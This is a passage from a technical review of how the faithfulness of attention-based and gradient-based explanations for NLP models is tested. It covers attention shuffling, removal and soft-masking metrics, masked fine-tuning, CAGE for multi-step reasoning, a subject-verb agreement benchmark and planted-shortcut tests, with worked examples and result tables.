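| Translation, Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Shuffling the attention weights barely reduced accuracy on sentiment classification but lowered it to about 35% on inference, close to chance with three possible answers. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this difference to what the weights depend on. With a single text, the attention layer scores each hidden state separately, so it works like a gate that scales each word's contribution, and the network can manage without it. With a pair of texts, the weights depend on both, and the network uses attention to relate the second text to the words of the first. In a similar result, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic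 Perspective* (2022) could not get Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary to produce different weights for question answering or inference.

Attention looked like a plausible explanation even on IMDB, where it mattered little and there was not much evidence that it was faithful. Annotators judged the three highest-weighted words relevant in 84% of the reviews they saw with the original weights.

Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights in BERT and in a translation Transformer, cumulatively across layers. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including classification of single texts, so the insensitivity to shuffling that Jain and Wallace reported does not carry over to Transformers. This is to be expected, since attention is the only part of a Transformer that moves information between tokens. The large drop from shuffling whole layers shows that the weights matter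 collectively, but it doesn't show that the word with the largest weight was the most important.

The weak correlations are more relevant to that question, and they recurred when Meister and colleagues trained BiLSTMs and small Transformers on three classification datasets. In both architectures, attention matched the importance of the internal vectors it was applied to much better than the importance of the input words. They also measured how evenly the input words influenced each internal vector, using entropy scaled so that 1 means equal influence. The Transformers averaged between 0.46 and 0.76, so their internal vectors were mixtures of many words.

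The argument about alternative weights also has a mathematical version for Transformers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) calls a head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them. The output is αT, where α is a row of attention weights and each row of T is one token's transformed value vector. If a nonzero row vector z satisfies zT = 0, then α + z gives the same output as α. Such a z must exist when the text has more tokens than T has independent columns.

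Each value vector in a BERT-base attention head has 64 numbers, so keeping the head's output fixed puts 64 conditions on any change to the attention weights. The weights must also still sum to one, which adds another condition. For a text of 179 tokens, this leaves at least 179 − 65 = 114 independent directions in which the weights could change without affecting the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) stresses that this is a practical problem for long inputs.

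*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises much the same objection as Wiegreffe and Pinter. The identifiability analysis lets the weights take any values, but a head must compute them from queries and keys. Short key vectors restrict which weights the head can produce, so identifiability also depends on key length. The objection seems right, but the restriction only reduces the number of alternative weights. In any case, non-identifiability means that other weights would have led to the same output, and the head still used the ones it computed.

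### Larger language models

Newer experiments restrict attention during training or push it in a chosen direction. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) proposed replacing a pretrained head's weights with their average over many texts, to see how much the model relies on adjusting its attention to each input. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) applies a related idea while training language models. Fixing the patterns of 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 1% in models with 124 million and 1 billion parameters. A fixed head has the same weights for every text, so those weights cannot explain why the model treated two texts differently.

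*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) went further and froze the query and key matrices at their random starting values. The models still performed competitively on language modelling. But both sets of models, like the equal-weights models above, could adapt to the restriction during training. The results show how much a Transformer can do without learned attention, so they are weak evidence about a model that did learn it.

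In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) intervened more directly. They added a constant to the matching score of every article, common preposition and punctuation mark in four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. Where they checked, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, although that result rests on two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing without driving it.

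That conclusion seems too strong. The increase was small in absolute terms, with the average weight in OPT rising from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and they confirmed it only for tokens five positions away. They were also looking for improvement, but if extra attention makes a model worse, its output still depends on attention. The experiment is better evidence against the narrower idea that a token contributes in proportion to the attention it receives.

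### Scores with the wrong sign

None of these manipulations checks whether a highlighted word supported the prediction or opposed it. The polarity test that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022 does. It takes the token x* with the largest absolute score w(x*), removes it, and records the fall in the model's confidence in its original answer ŷ:

ΔC = f(x)_ŷ − f(x without x*)_ŷ

The score violates polarity if w(x*) and ΔC have opposite signs, for example when a token has a positive score but removing it raises the confidence. Liu and colleagues removed tokens in three ways (deleting the token, masking its attention and replacing it with a mask symbol) and averaged the results to limit the effect of any one method.

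They ran the test on six tasks with nine datasets: sentiment (SST and Yelp), topic classification (AG News and 20 Newsgroups), paraphrase detection (QQP), inference (SNLI), question answering (bAbI) and questions about images (VQA 2.0 and GQA). The two Transformers in the study appeared only in the image tasks. The table gives the average share of violations:

| | Recurrent and convolutional models | Transformers |
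|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.434 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.069 | 0.212 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Gradient times input | 0.121 | 0.501 |

Only random scores did worse than raw attention in the first column. Attention scores are all positive, so the method fails whenever its top token counts against the prediction, for example when that token praises the service in a review that the model labels negative.

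Multiplying attention by the gradient helps partly because the gradient's sign indicates whether a token raises or lowers the model's confidence, but the gradient's size also helps. Liu and colleagues tested the two separately. On Yelp, violations fell from 31% for raw attention to 16% with the sign alone, 15% with the size alone and 2% with both. On AG News, the rate was 18% with the sign alone and 7% with the size alone. A token with a large attention weight but a tiny gradient probably matters little, and whether removing it raises or lowers the confidence may be close to chance. Multiplying by the gradient's size moves such tokens down the ranking.

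The best method on Transformers, the second version of gradient-weighted attention by Chefer and colleagues, also suggests that signed scores aren't essential, because it uses the sign only to discard opposing evidence.

The violation rate for gradient times input rose from 12% to 50%, slightly worse than for random scores. The change of task may explain some of the increase, because the first column averages over many text datasets. But Liu and colleagues also found that violations increased for almost every method when they added layers to simpler models on Yelp and SST. The cancellations in layer normalization described earlier could well also flip signs. Liu and colleagues did not test whether correcting the gradients, as CP-LRP and AttnLRP do, would repair the signs.

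The test uses only one token per text and does not account for the size of the effect. A method can pass with a token that barely matters, as long as removing it moves the confidence in the right direction.

### Why gradient times input needs different tests

Attention weights are a step in the model's computation, so researchers can overwrite them and measure how the output changes. Gradient-times-input scores are calculated afterwards and the model never uses them, so shuffling them would leave every prediction unchanged, whether or not the scores were faithful. Researchers also cannot search for alternative gradients that give the same output, because a given model, input and output have only one gradient.

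Overwriting the attention weights doesn't show that gradient times input is wrong either, because it changes the function that the scores describe. In the four-word example, with the weights held fixed, the contributions to the average of 1.3 are −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 1.2 under the original weights and 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.6 under the substitutes. Gradient times input, applied to the hidden states, gives exactly these numbers in each case. The explanations differ because the calculations differ, although both calculations give the same total.

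A fairer challenge would be to train a second model that keeps the predictions but changes the gradients. The adversarial models in this dispute were trained to change only the attention weights.

Researchers in this dispute otherwise used gradients mainly as a standard of comparison, and Jain and Wallace say they do not regard them as ground truth. A disagreement between attention and gradients cannot alone show which is wrong. Gradients agree more closely with leave-one-out results, which counts in their favour, but that finding comes from networks with one attention layer, which was held fixed, and no layer normalization between the embeddings and the answer. Gradient times input has the fewest sources of error under those conditions.

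## Tests that remove or restore input tokens

Researchers can test both attention scores and gradient scores by removing tokens from the input, rerunning the model and measuring how much the prediction changes. Leave-one-out removes a single token each time. Most researchers instead remove many tokens in order of their scores and track the output as they do so, or start from an empty text and restore the tokens one by one.

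### Removal curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, defined two measures that are now common. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class, and let r be the tokens with the highest scores. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important tokens makes the prediction worse, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone are enough to make the prediction. Both scores depend on how many tokens count as important, so DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

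Suppose the film-review classifier adds up contributions of −1.0 for "slow", +0.2 for "but", +0.8 for "deeply" and +2.0 for "moving", then turns the sum z into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The full review has a sum of 2.0 and a probability of 0.881. Without "moving", the sum is zero and the probability is 0.5, so the comprehensiveness of "moving" is 0.381. "Moving" alone also gives a sum of 2.0, so its sufficiency is zero, the score a perfect explanation would get.

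Removing all the words one at a time gives a curve:

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest signed score first | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.310 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
| Highest absolute score first | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| Lowest signed score first | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.832 |

The curve should fall quickly when the most relevant words are removed first, so a low average is good, and it should stay high when the least relevant are removed first. The second row uses scores of the right size but without their signs. It does clearly worse than the first because "slow" is removed second, which makes the probability rise again. Attention scores also lack signs, so they have the same disadvantage in any test that tracks support for one class.

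Ali and colleagues used two related measures. For activation, they start with a text of only unknown-word symbols and restore the original tokens from the highest score to the lowest. They track the probability of the correct class and report the area under the curve, where higher is better. In the example, this means reading the last row from right to left, because restoring the highest-scoring words first produces the same partial texts, in reverse order, as removing the lowest-scoring words first.

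The pruning test removes tokens from the smallest absolute score to the largest and measures the squared change in the model's logits. The area under the curve of this change should be small, because tokens with scores near zero shouldn't matter. Missing signs do less harm in this test because the order ignores them.

### Attention against gradients on nine datasets

Ali and colleagues ran both tests on nine datasets. Seven are text: two of film reviews, three of tweets and two of dialogue. The other two are the MNIST digits and BACE, a set of 1,522 molecules labelled by whether they bind to a certain enzyme. The table gives the results for SST-2 and BACE. In it, "gradient-weighted attention" refers to the second version by Chefer and colleagues.

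| | SST-2, activation (higher is better) | SST-2, pruning (lower is better) | BACE, activation | BACE, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.624 | 1.95 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 2.56 | 0.620 | 1.99 |
| Attention flow | 0.711 | 2.52 | 0.637 | 1.87 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.653 | 1.77 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.821 | 2.26 | 0.675 | 1.66 |
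| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.646 | 2.06 |
| CP-LRP, attention heads only | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.645 | 2.08 |
| CP-LRP, normalization only | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.702 | 1.65 |
| CP-LRP | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.707 | 1.61 |

CP-LRP came first in both tests on all nine datasets. In the activation test on SST-2, the three methods that use only attention weights barely beat adding tokens in random order, and rollout and flow did no better than using the last layer's attention weights. Plain gradient times input did far better than all three, even though, as described earlier, its scores do not sum to the model's output.

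Attention probably does worse partly because its scores have no sign. In the activation test on SST-2, rollout achieved 20% of CP-LRP's improvement over a random order. In the pruning test, which sorts by absolute value, it achieved 64%. On the IMDB film reviews, the figures were 24% and 74%. The two tests use different scales, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but attention seems much better at identifying words that don't matter than words that support a given class.

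Ali and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are better than those from attention alone. In the activation test, this holds on every dataset except BACE, where rollout did better than gradient times input. In the pruning test, rollout did better than plain gradient times input on four of the nine datasets: BACE, the tweets labelled for hate speech and both sets of dialogue. The differences were small outside BACE (6.55 against 6.69 on the hate-speech tweets, for example), and Ali and colleagues give no margins of error.

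Gradient times input did worst on BACE, where its pruning results were worse than those of a random order. The distortion in layer normalization seems to be responsible, because holding the normalization factor fixed lowered the pruning error from 2.06 to 1.65, while holding the attention weights fixed made no difference. Normalization also accounts for nearly all of CP-LRP's advantage at activation on SST-2, and correcting only the attention heads slightly worsened the activation result on IMDB, from 0.920 to 0.911.

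The attention methods also failed to different degrees. On the MNIST digits, last-layer attention scored 0.862 in the activation test, not far below gradient times input at 0.942, while rollout scored only 0.358, barely above random. In the pruning test, rollout was much worse than random (115.2 against 69.8). The network had only two layers, so rollout's poor results can't come from tracing attention back through many layers.

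Attention scores are much faster to compute. Last-layer attention took 0.0002 seconds per sentence on SST-2, compared with 0.012 seconds for CP-LRP. But the prediction itself took 0.024 seconds, so the time saved rarely matters in practice.

### Other classifiers and other ways to combine the gradient

DeYoung and colleagues had already compared attention with gradients on classifiers that placed an LSTM and a single attention layer on top of BERT. On all five datasets where they used this design, gradients gave higher comprehensiveness than attention, for example 0.180 against 0.105 on natural language inference. On four of the five, however, attention had slightly better sufficiency. On those four, the tokens with the most attention supported the prediction slightly better on their own, but removing them affected it less. Redundancy, which weakens leave-one-out on long reviews, could also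 produce this pattern, because when a review repeats its praise, one phrase can be enough for the prediction without being necessary.

Both methods usually did worse than LIME, which repeatedly hides random parts of a text and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Because LIME is fitted to the effects of removing words, it has an advantage in tests that also remove them.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) covered more kinds of network in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT on natural language inference, film reviews and tweets, with five training runs of each. They masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, highest scores first, and measured how far performance fell. They tested no attention-based method. Gradient-based methods did best, ahead of LIME, sampled Shapley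 values and occlusion (their name for leave-one-out). A version of gradient times input did particularly well on natural language inference with all three kinds of network.

That result came from a different version of gradient times input than the one Ali and colleagues used, although the two findings seem to agree. Multiplying an embedding by its gradient entry by entry gives several hundred products, and two common ways to combine them into one score are the mean and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Atanasova and colleagues tried both and got their good results with the norm. The mean is the dot product divided by a constant, so it ranks tokens exactly as the dot product used by Ali and colleagues does.

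| Average over five properties | Inference | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| BERT, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| BERT, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| LSTM, mean | 0.432 | 0.481 | 0.441 |
| LSTM, L2 norm | 0.820 | 0.685 | 0.693 |

These averages combine the removal test with four other properties, including agreement with human annotators and consistency between similar models, so they don't measure faithfulness alone. But the gap is large, and with BERT on film reviews, the mean version did worse than random scores.

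The gap between the mean and the norm is more likely to come from cancellation inside each token than from smoothing. If a token has products of 3 and −3, its dot product is zero but its norm is 4.2. The norm therefore picks up tokens whose embeddings interact strongly with the gradient, but it loses the sign. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens, but dividing every score by the same constant can't change their order. Problems with layer normalization may add to the gap in BERT, but they can't explain it in the LSTMs.

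The two studies agree that gradients contain useful information about importance, but not that the signed dot product is a good way to extract it.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to all these tests is that a text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data. If a classifier changes its answer when a text is reduced to a row of unknown-word symbols with "moving" at the end, it may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be responding unpredictably to unfamiliar input.

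*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) shows that the problem also affects models pretrained with a mask symbol. Models such as BERT learn to fill in masked words, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, whereas a removal curve goes up to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning for a task may also undo what they learned about the symbol. When Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, in the usual way and then masked every token, its performance fell below that of always guessing the most common class. A model that treated masks as missing information would have done at least as well as that guess.

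Comparing each method with a random order corrects for some of this, since random removal produces strange texts too, but one ordering may still produce stranger texts than another. Models can also stay confident without good reason. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work by Feng and colleagues in which models kept their predictions even when the input was cut to a few words that looked like nonsense to people.

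Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on texts with the supposedly important tokens removed, so that the altered texts are familiar to it. Madsen and colleagues list several drawbacks. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the retrained model is no longer the one people wanted to explain. If the importance scores depend on the correct label, the pattern of missing words may reveal that label to the retrained model. If a text contains the same evidence twice, the retrained model can learn to use the remaining copy, which makes a correct explanation look wrong.

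### Soft masking

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduced less drastic tests, which remove part of each token according to its score instead of deleting some tokens and keeping others whole. They keep each number in a token's embedding with probability q and otherwise set it to zero. For soft sufficiency, q is the token's score sᵢ, so more important tokens keep more of their numbers. For soft comprehensiveness, q is 1 − sᵢ, so more important tokens lose more. A BERT-base embedding has 768 numbers, so a token with a score of 0.25 keeps about 192 of them in the first test and 576 in the second.

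With X′ for the damaged text and p for the probability of the original prediction, the two measures are

soft sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(X) − p(X′))

soft comprehensiveness = max(0, p(X) − p(X′))

In this version, higher scores are better for both measures. Researchers then rescale the scores using the effect of removing the whole text, to compare different models. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses both the soft and the ordinary measures and describes the soft ones as more robust.

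Soft masking resembles dropout, a training technique that also sets randomly chosen numbers to zero, so its inputs may resemble the model's training inputs more than rows of mask symbols do. But dropout usually removes a small, fixed proportion, whereas a token with a score of 0.05 loses 95% of its embedding in the sufficiency test. The measures also depend on the size of the scores, not just their order, so two methods that rank every token identically can get different results if one spreads its scores more evenly or the researcher scales them differently. This makes soft masking awkward for comparing peaked attention scores with flatter gradient scores, unlike measures that keep a fixed amount of text.

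### Models trained on incomplete text

Madsen and colleagues changed the model instead of the test. During fine-tuning, they left half of the texts in each batch intact and masked tokens in the other half, at a rate drawn at random between 0% and 100% for each text. This taught the model to handle any combination of missing tokens. Across 16 classification datasets, it did not reduce performance on complete texts, though training took up to slightly more than twice as long.

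They also tested statistically whether the model's internal activations on masked texts resembled its earlier activations on similar texts. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. Passing can't prove that a masked text is familiar to the model, but earlier removal studies had not checked for this at all.

Madsen and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring tokens in steps and recomputed the scores after each step, so that a second copy of the same evidence could move up the ranking once the first was masked. The table gives the area between the performance curve for a random masking order and each method's curve. Higher is better, and a negative number means worse than random. The bAbI-2 questions require two facts to answer.

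| | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Integrated gradients and leave-one-out did much better with signed scores, because the test can then remove the words that support the predicted label and keep those that oppose it, which pushes the model towards the other label. Gradient times input did worse with signed scores, and was worse than random on SST-2.

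This result seems to directly contradict Ali and colleagues, who found that gradient times input worked well on the same film reviews. The results may differ because the two teams took the gradient at different points. RoBERTa, like BERT, normalizes the sum of each word's embedding and its position vector before the first layer, so the scores of everything in that sum add up to almost zero. Madsen and colleagues scored only the word's part, so each word's score was roughly the negative of the score for whatever the model had added to it, such as the position vector. Ali and colleagues used embeddings that already included the positions. If this explains the difference, whether the method works depends on a seemingly minor choice in the code.

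Leave-one-out and the search for the best order scored best, but both rely on masking, as the test does, and the search directly optimizes the test result. Madsen and colleagues did not include attention scores, CP-LRP or AttnLRP, so their table doesn't show how the comparison in Ali and colleagues would look with familiar inputs. Their solution also helps only with models fine-tuned in this way, not with models already in use.

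*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to pretraining. Its language model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. Pretraining covered 1.2 trillion tokens and every masking rate from 0% to 100%, so a missing word is a normal input for the model. On standard benchmarks, it scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

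They define a token's importance as the fall in the output logit when the mask symbol replaces the token, and estimate it with integrated gradients along a straight line from the mask's embedding to the token's. They describe this path as running through states that the model processed in training, which is true only of its two ends. A vector halfway between the embeddings of "moving" and the mask is not the embedding of any token. Nguyen notes this weakness of integrated gradients in language models generally. Replacing the token itself avoids the problem but requires one run of the model per token.

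Most large language models predict the next token and have no trained symbol for a missing word, so removal tests on them are still open to the original objection. *ReAGent* (2024) reduces the problem by replacing tokens with words that RoBERTa predicts for the gap. This keeps the text fairly natural, but a replacement may preserve some of the original meaning or introduce a new one, so the test no longer measures only the effect of the token's absence.

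### Scores for generated text

A language model generates each token by classification over its vocabulary, so any method that explains classifiers can also explain a generated token. The analyst takes that token's logit or probability as the output and scores all the preceding tokens. *ReAGent* uses the soft measures to test such scores on six GPT and OPT models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters.

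Token rankings depend on which output is explained. Nguyen used integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B to explain the same generated tokens through their logits, probabilities and log-probabilities. The three rankings of the prompt tokens had rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with one another. The logit depends on the chosen token alone, while the probability also depends on its competitors, so a word that raises the logits of all the candidates can score highly for the logit but not for the probability.

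Nguyen argues that a removal test has to match what the scores are meant to explain. It should remove only tokens that were allowed to receive credit, keep everything else fixed and measure the same output. If the scores explain a whole answer, the test should calculate how likely the original answer is after the removal instead of letting the model write a new answer, which would test something else.

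With a test matched in this way, the rankings from integrated gradients beat random ones for 91% of the generated tokens when Nguyen removed the top tokens, and for 78% when he restored them. Yet the scores were far from adding up to the change in the output that they were supposed to explain. The size of that error said little about how well a ranking did in the test, with correlations of −0.26 for removal and −0.22 for restoration. As with plain gradient times input, the rankings could be useful even though the totals were wrong. (Beating a random order is a low bar, however.)

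### Influence through the model's earlier output

Scores for one generated token can miss much of the prompt's influence when the model reasons in steps. Suppose the prompt is "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 apples. He eats 2." The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". The final step depends mostly on the 12, which the model wrote itself. The number of boxes matters just as much, but it affects the final step through the first one.

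A common way to explain a longer answer is to compute attribution scores for each generated token, discard the scores assigned to the model's own earlier output, and add up the rest. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025), Walker and Ewetz object that this discards the prompt's indirect influence through that earlier output. Their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), keeps it.

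CAGE starts with any method that scores earlier tokens for each generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each generated token's scores by their sum. The results form a matrix A, in which each entry is the share of one token's prediction that comes from one earlier token. The total influence over all paths is then

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A covers direct influence, A² covers influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum is finite because influence only runs forwards through the text.

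Suppose we divide the apple problem into whole sentences instead of tokens, and the final step gets a share of 0.1 directly from the sentence about boxes, 0.2 from the sentence about eating and 0.7 from the first step. The first step in turn gets 0.9 from the sentence about boxes and 0.1 from the sentence about eating.

| Influence on the final step | Boxes | Eating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0.1 | 0.2 |
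| Through the first step | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Total | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Direct scores make the second sentence look twice as important as the first, and CAGE reverses the order.

The calculation is much like attention rollout, with generated tokens in place of layers, and it makes some of the same assumptions: influence is never negative, none of it is lost, and shares multiply along a path. Walker and Ewetz defend these as practical choices. When they allowed negative scores and dropped the normalization, positive and negative influences cancelled and some values grew out of control. In a smaller test on 100 examples, normalization clearly helped when the scores came from removing sentences, but made almost no difference when they came from attention multiplied by integrated gradients.

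CAGE was tested with five base methods. Three alter the input. The first replaces sentences with end-of-text symbols and measures the fall in the answer's log-probability. The second, context length probing, measures the change in the whole predicted distribution. The third is ReAGent. The other two methods use integrated gradients, either alone or multiplied by attention weights. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. The tasks were repeating facts from a prompt, answering multi-step questions and solving arithmetic word problems.

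For the removal test, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text symbols, highest scores first, and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE improved the result in all 120 comparisons, across two versions of the test. The average gain was 11% on the facts and multi-step questions and 16% on the arithmetic. The table gives the area under the removal curve for the arithmetic problems, where lower is better:

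| | Llama 3 8B, direct scores | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct scores | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| Context length probing | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| ReAGent | 0.277 | 0.218 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.285 | 0.221 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

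The gains are mostly above 20% for ReAGent and sentence replacement but only 2% to 5% for the two gradient-based methods. On Llama 3 8B, the choice of base method mattered far more than whether CAGE was used. Integrated gradients with CAGE did much worse than sentence replacement without it. Multiplying by attention gave no clear benefit on either model.

Sentence replacement and context length probing have an advantage in this test because they compute their scores with the same end-of-text symbols that the test uses. A run of these symbols in the middle of a prompt is also very unusual input for these models, so the out-of-distribution objection fully applies. The study omits plain attention, rollout, gradient times input and LRP, so it can't show whether the ranking Ali and colleagues found on small classifiers also holds for larger models that generate text.

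The 40% average gain that Walker and Ewetz report in their summary comes from a different measure, attribution coverage. They inserted irrelevant sentences into the arithmetic problems and treated all the original sentences as necessary. Coverage is the fraction of these necessary sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an even share of the score. CAGE raised it in 17 of 20 comparisons, from 0.196 to 0.458 in the best case (ReAGent on Qwen 3 4B). The three losses were small and all involved the gradient-based methods. But a faithful explanation can have low coverage, because a model may rely much more on one necessary sentence than on another, or not use one at all.

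## Tests in which the right answer is known

Removal tests damage the input, so researchers can't easily tell how much of a result comes from the damage. Other tests leave the text intact. Researchers choose a task in which the model must use particular tokens, then check whether those tokens get the highest scores. They take the right answer from a rule of grammar, or from a clue they planted in the training data, to avoid Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human annotations.

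### Subject-verb agreement

Abnar and Zuidema had already tested attention scores on sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject. In 2025, Arras and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences to build a benchmark on the same rule. Each sentence has one to four distracting nouns between the subject and the verb, all opposite to the subject in grammatical number. Arras and colleagues identified the subjects with an automatic parser and discarded unclear cases, which left about 29,000 sentences. BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama 3 receive only the words before the verb, so the median input is 28 tokens for BERT and 8 or 9 for the others.

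The tests used two sizes of each model, which chose the correct verb form in 92% to 97% of sentences. Only the correct choices were explained. The explained output was the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong one, so a token gets no credit for making both "is" and "are" more likely.

They used four measures of accuracy. Suppose a method gives "the keys to the cabinet" the scores 0.1, 0.9, −0.2, 0.3 and 1.2, so that "cabinet" wrongly comes first:

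| Measure | What it records | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 pointing | Whether the subject has one of the two highest scores | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the subject's rank | 0.5 |
| Relevance mass | The subject's share of all the positive scores | 0.36 |
| Per-token accuracy | The share of tokens with the expected sign: positive for the subject, zero or negative for the rest | 0.4 |

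Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the methods, ALTI-Logit, in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. ALTI-Logit extends ALTI so that its scores depend on the chosen output. It calculates how much the vector at each position adds to the logit through each attention layer, then uses ALTI to divide that amount among the input tokens. If a vector adds 2 to the logit and 30% of the vector came from "keys", then "keys" gets 0.6. The feed-forward networks also add to the logit, but the method does not trace their share back to the tokens.

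These are the top-2 pointing results:

| | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
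| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

Gradient times input did slightly worse than random scores on GPT-2 small and not much better on GPT-2 XL. On Llama 3 it was clearly above chance but far behind AttnLRP. Chance is much lower on BERT because its inputs are longer, and gradient times input scored well above it, at 0.292. But the gradient norm, which comes from the same gradient, reached 0.775.

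AttnLRP was best on Llama 3 and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ. Even the best methods gave the subject only about 40% of the positive score or less, so they usually found it but gave most of the score to other tokens.

The reciprocal ranks and the relevance mass mostly led to the same conclusions, but per-token accuracy led to different ones. Gradient times input scored highest on it, at 0.497 to 0.608. Per-token accuracy seems unsuitable because nearly all the tokens lie outside the subject, so a method that gave every token a negative score would get about 0.96 on BERT without finding the subject.

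The benchmark includes no purely attention-based score. Arras and colleagues left out rollout and ALTI because earlier studies found they performed worse and because their scores are not usually tied to a particular output. ALTI-Logit uses the attention weights but combines them with the value vectors, the residual connections and the readout. Its strong results on GPT-2 therefore don't show that attention weights alone would be enough to identify the subject.

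Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, but they counted the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when that subject belonged to another verb. With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

That error doesn't affect another of their tasks, in which the model completes sentences such as "After Tom and Anna left the shop, Tom gave a coat to". The answer is "Anna", so the earlier "Anna" should get the highest score. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of 1.0 and the gradient norm had 0.86. Gradient times input had 0.111, less than half the 0.245 that random scores achieved. A method that only added noise would score close to chance, so something must have pushed the right name down the ranking.

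### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in the training data so that they knew which words an explanation should highlight. They were interested in debugging, where a developer would want an explanation to reveal, for example, that a sentiment classifier has learned to look for "3 out of 10" and ignore the rest of a review. Common methods disagreed badly. In one film review, the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score, while gradient times input gave it the lowest.

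They added new tokens to the vocabulary and used them to create three kinds of shortcut:

- One of two marker tokens appears in the text, and each marker stands for one label.
- A marker determines the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Both markers appear, and their order determines the label.

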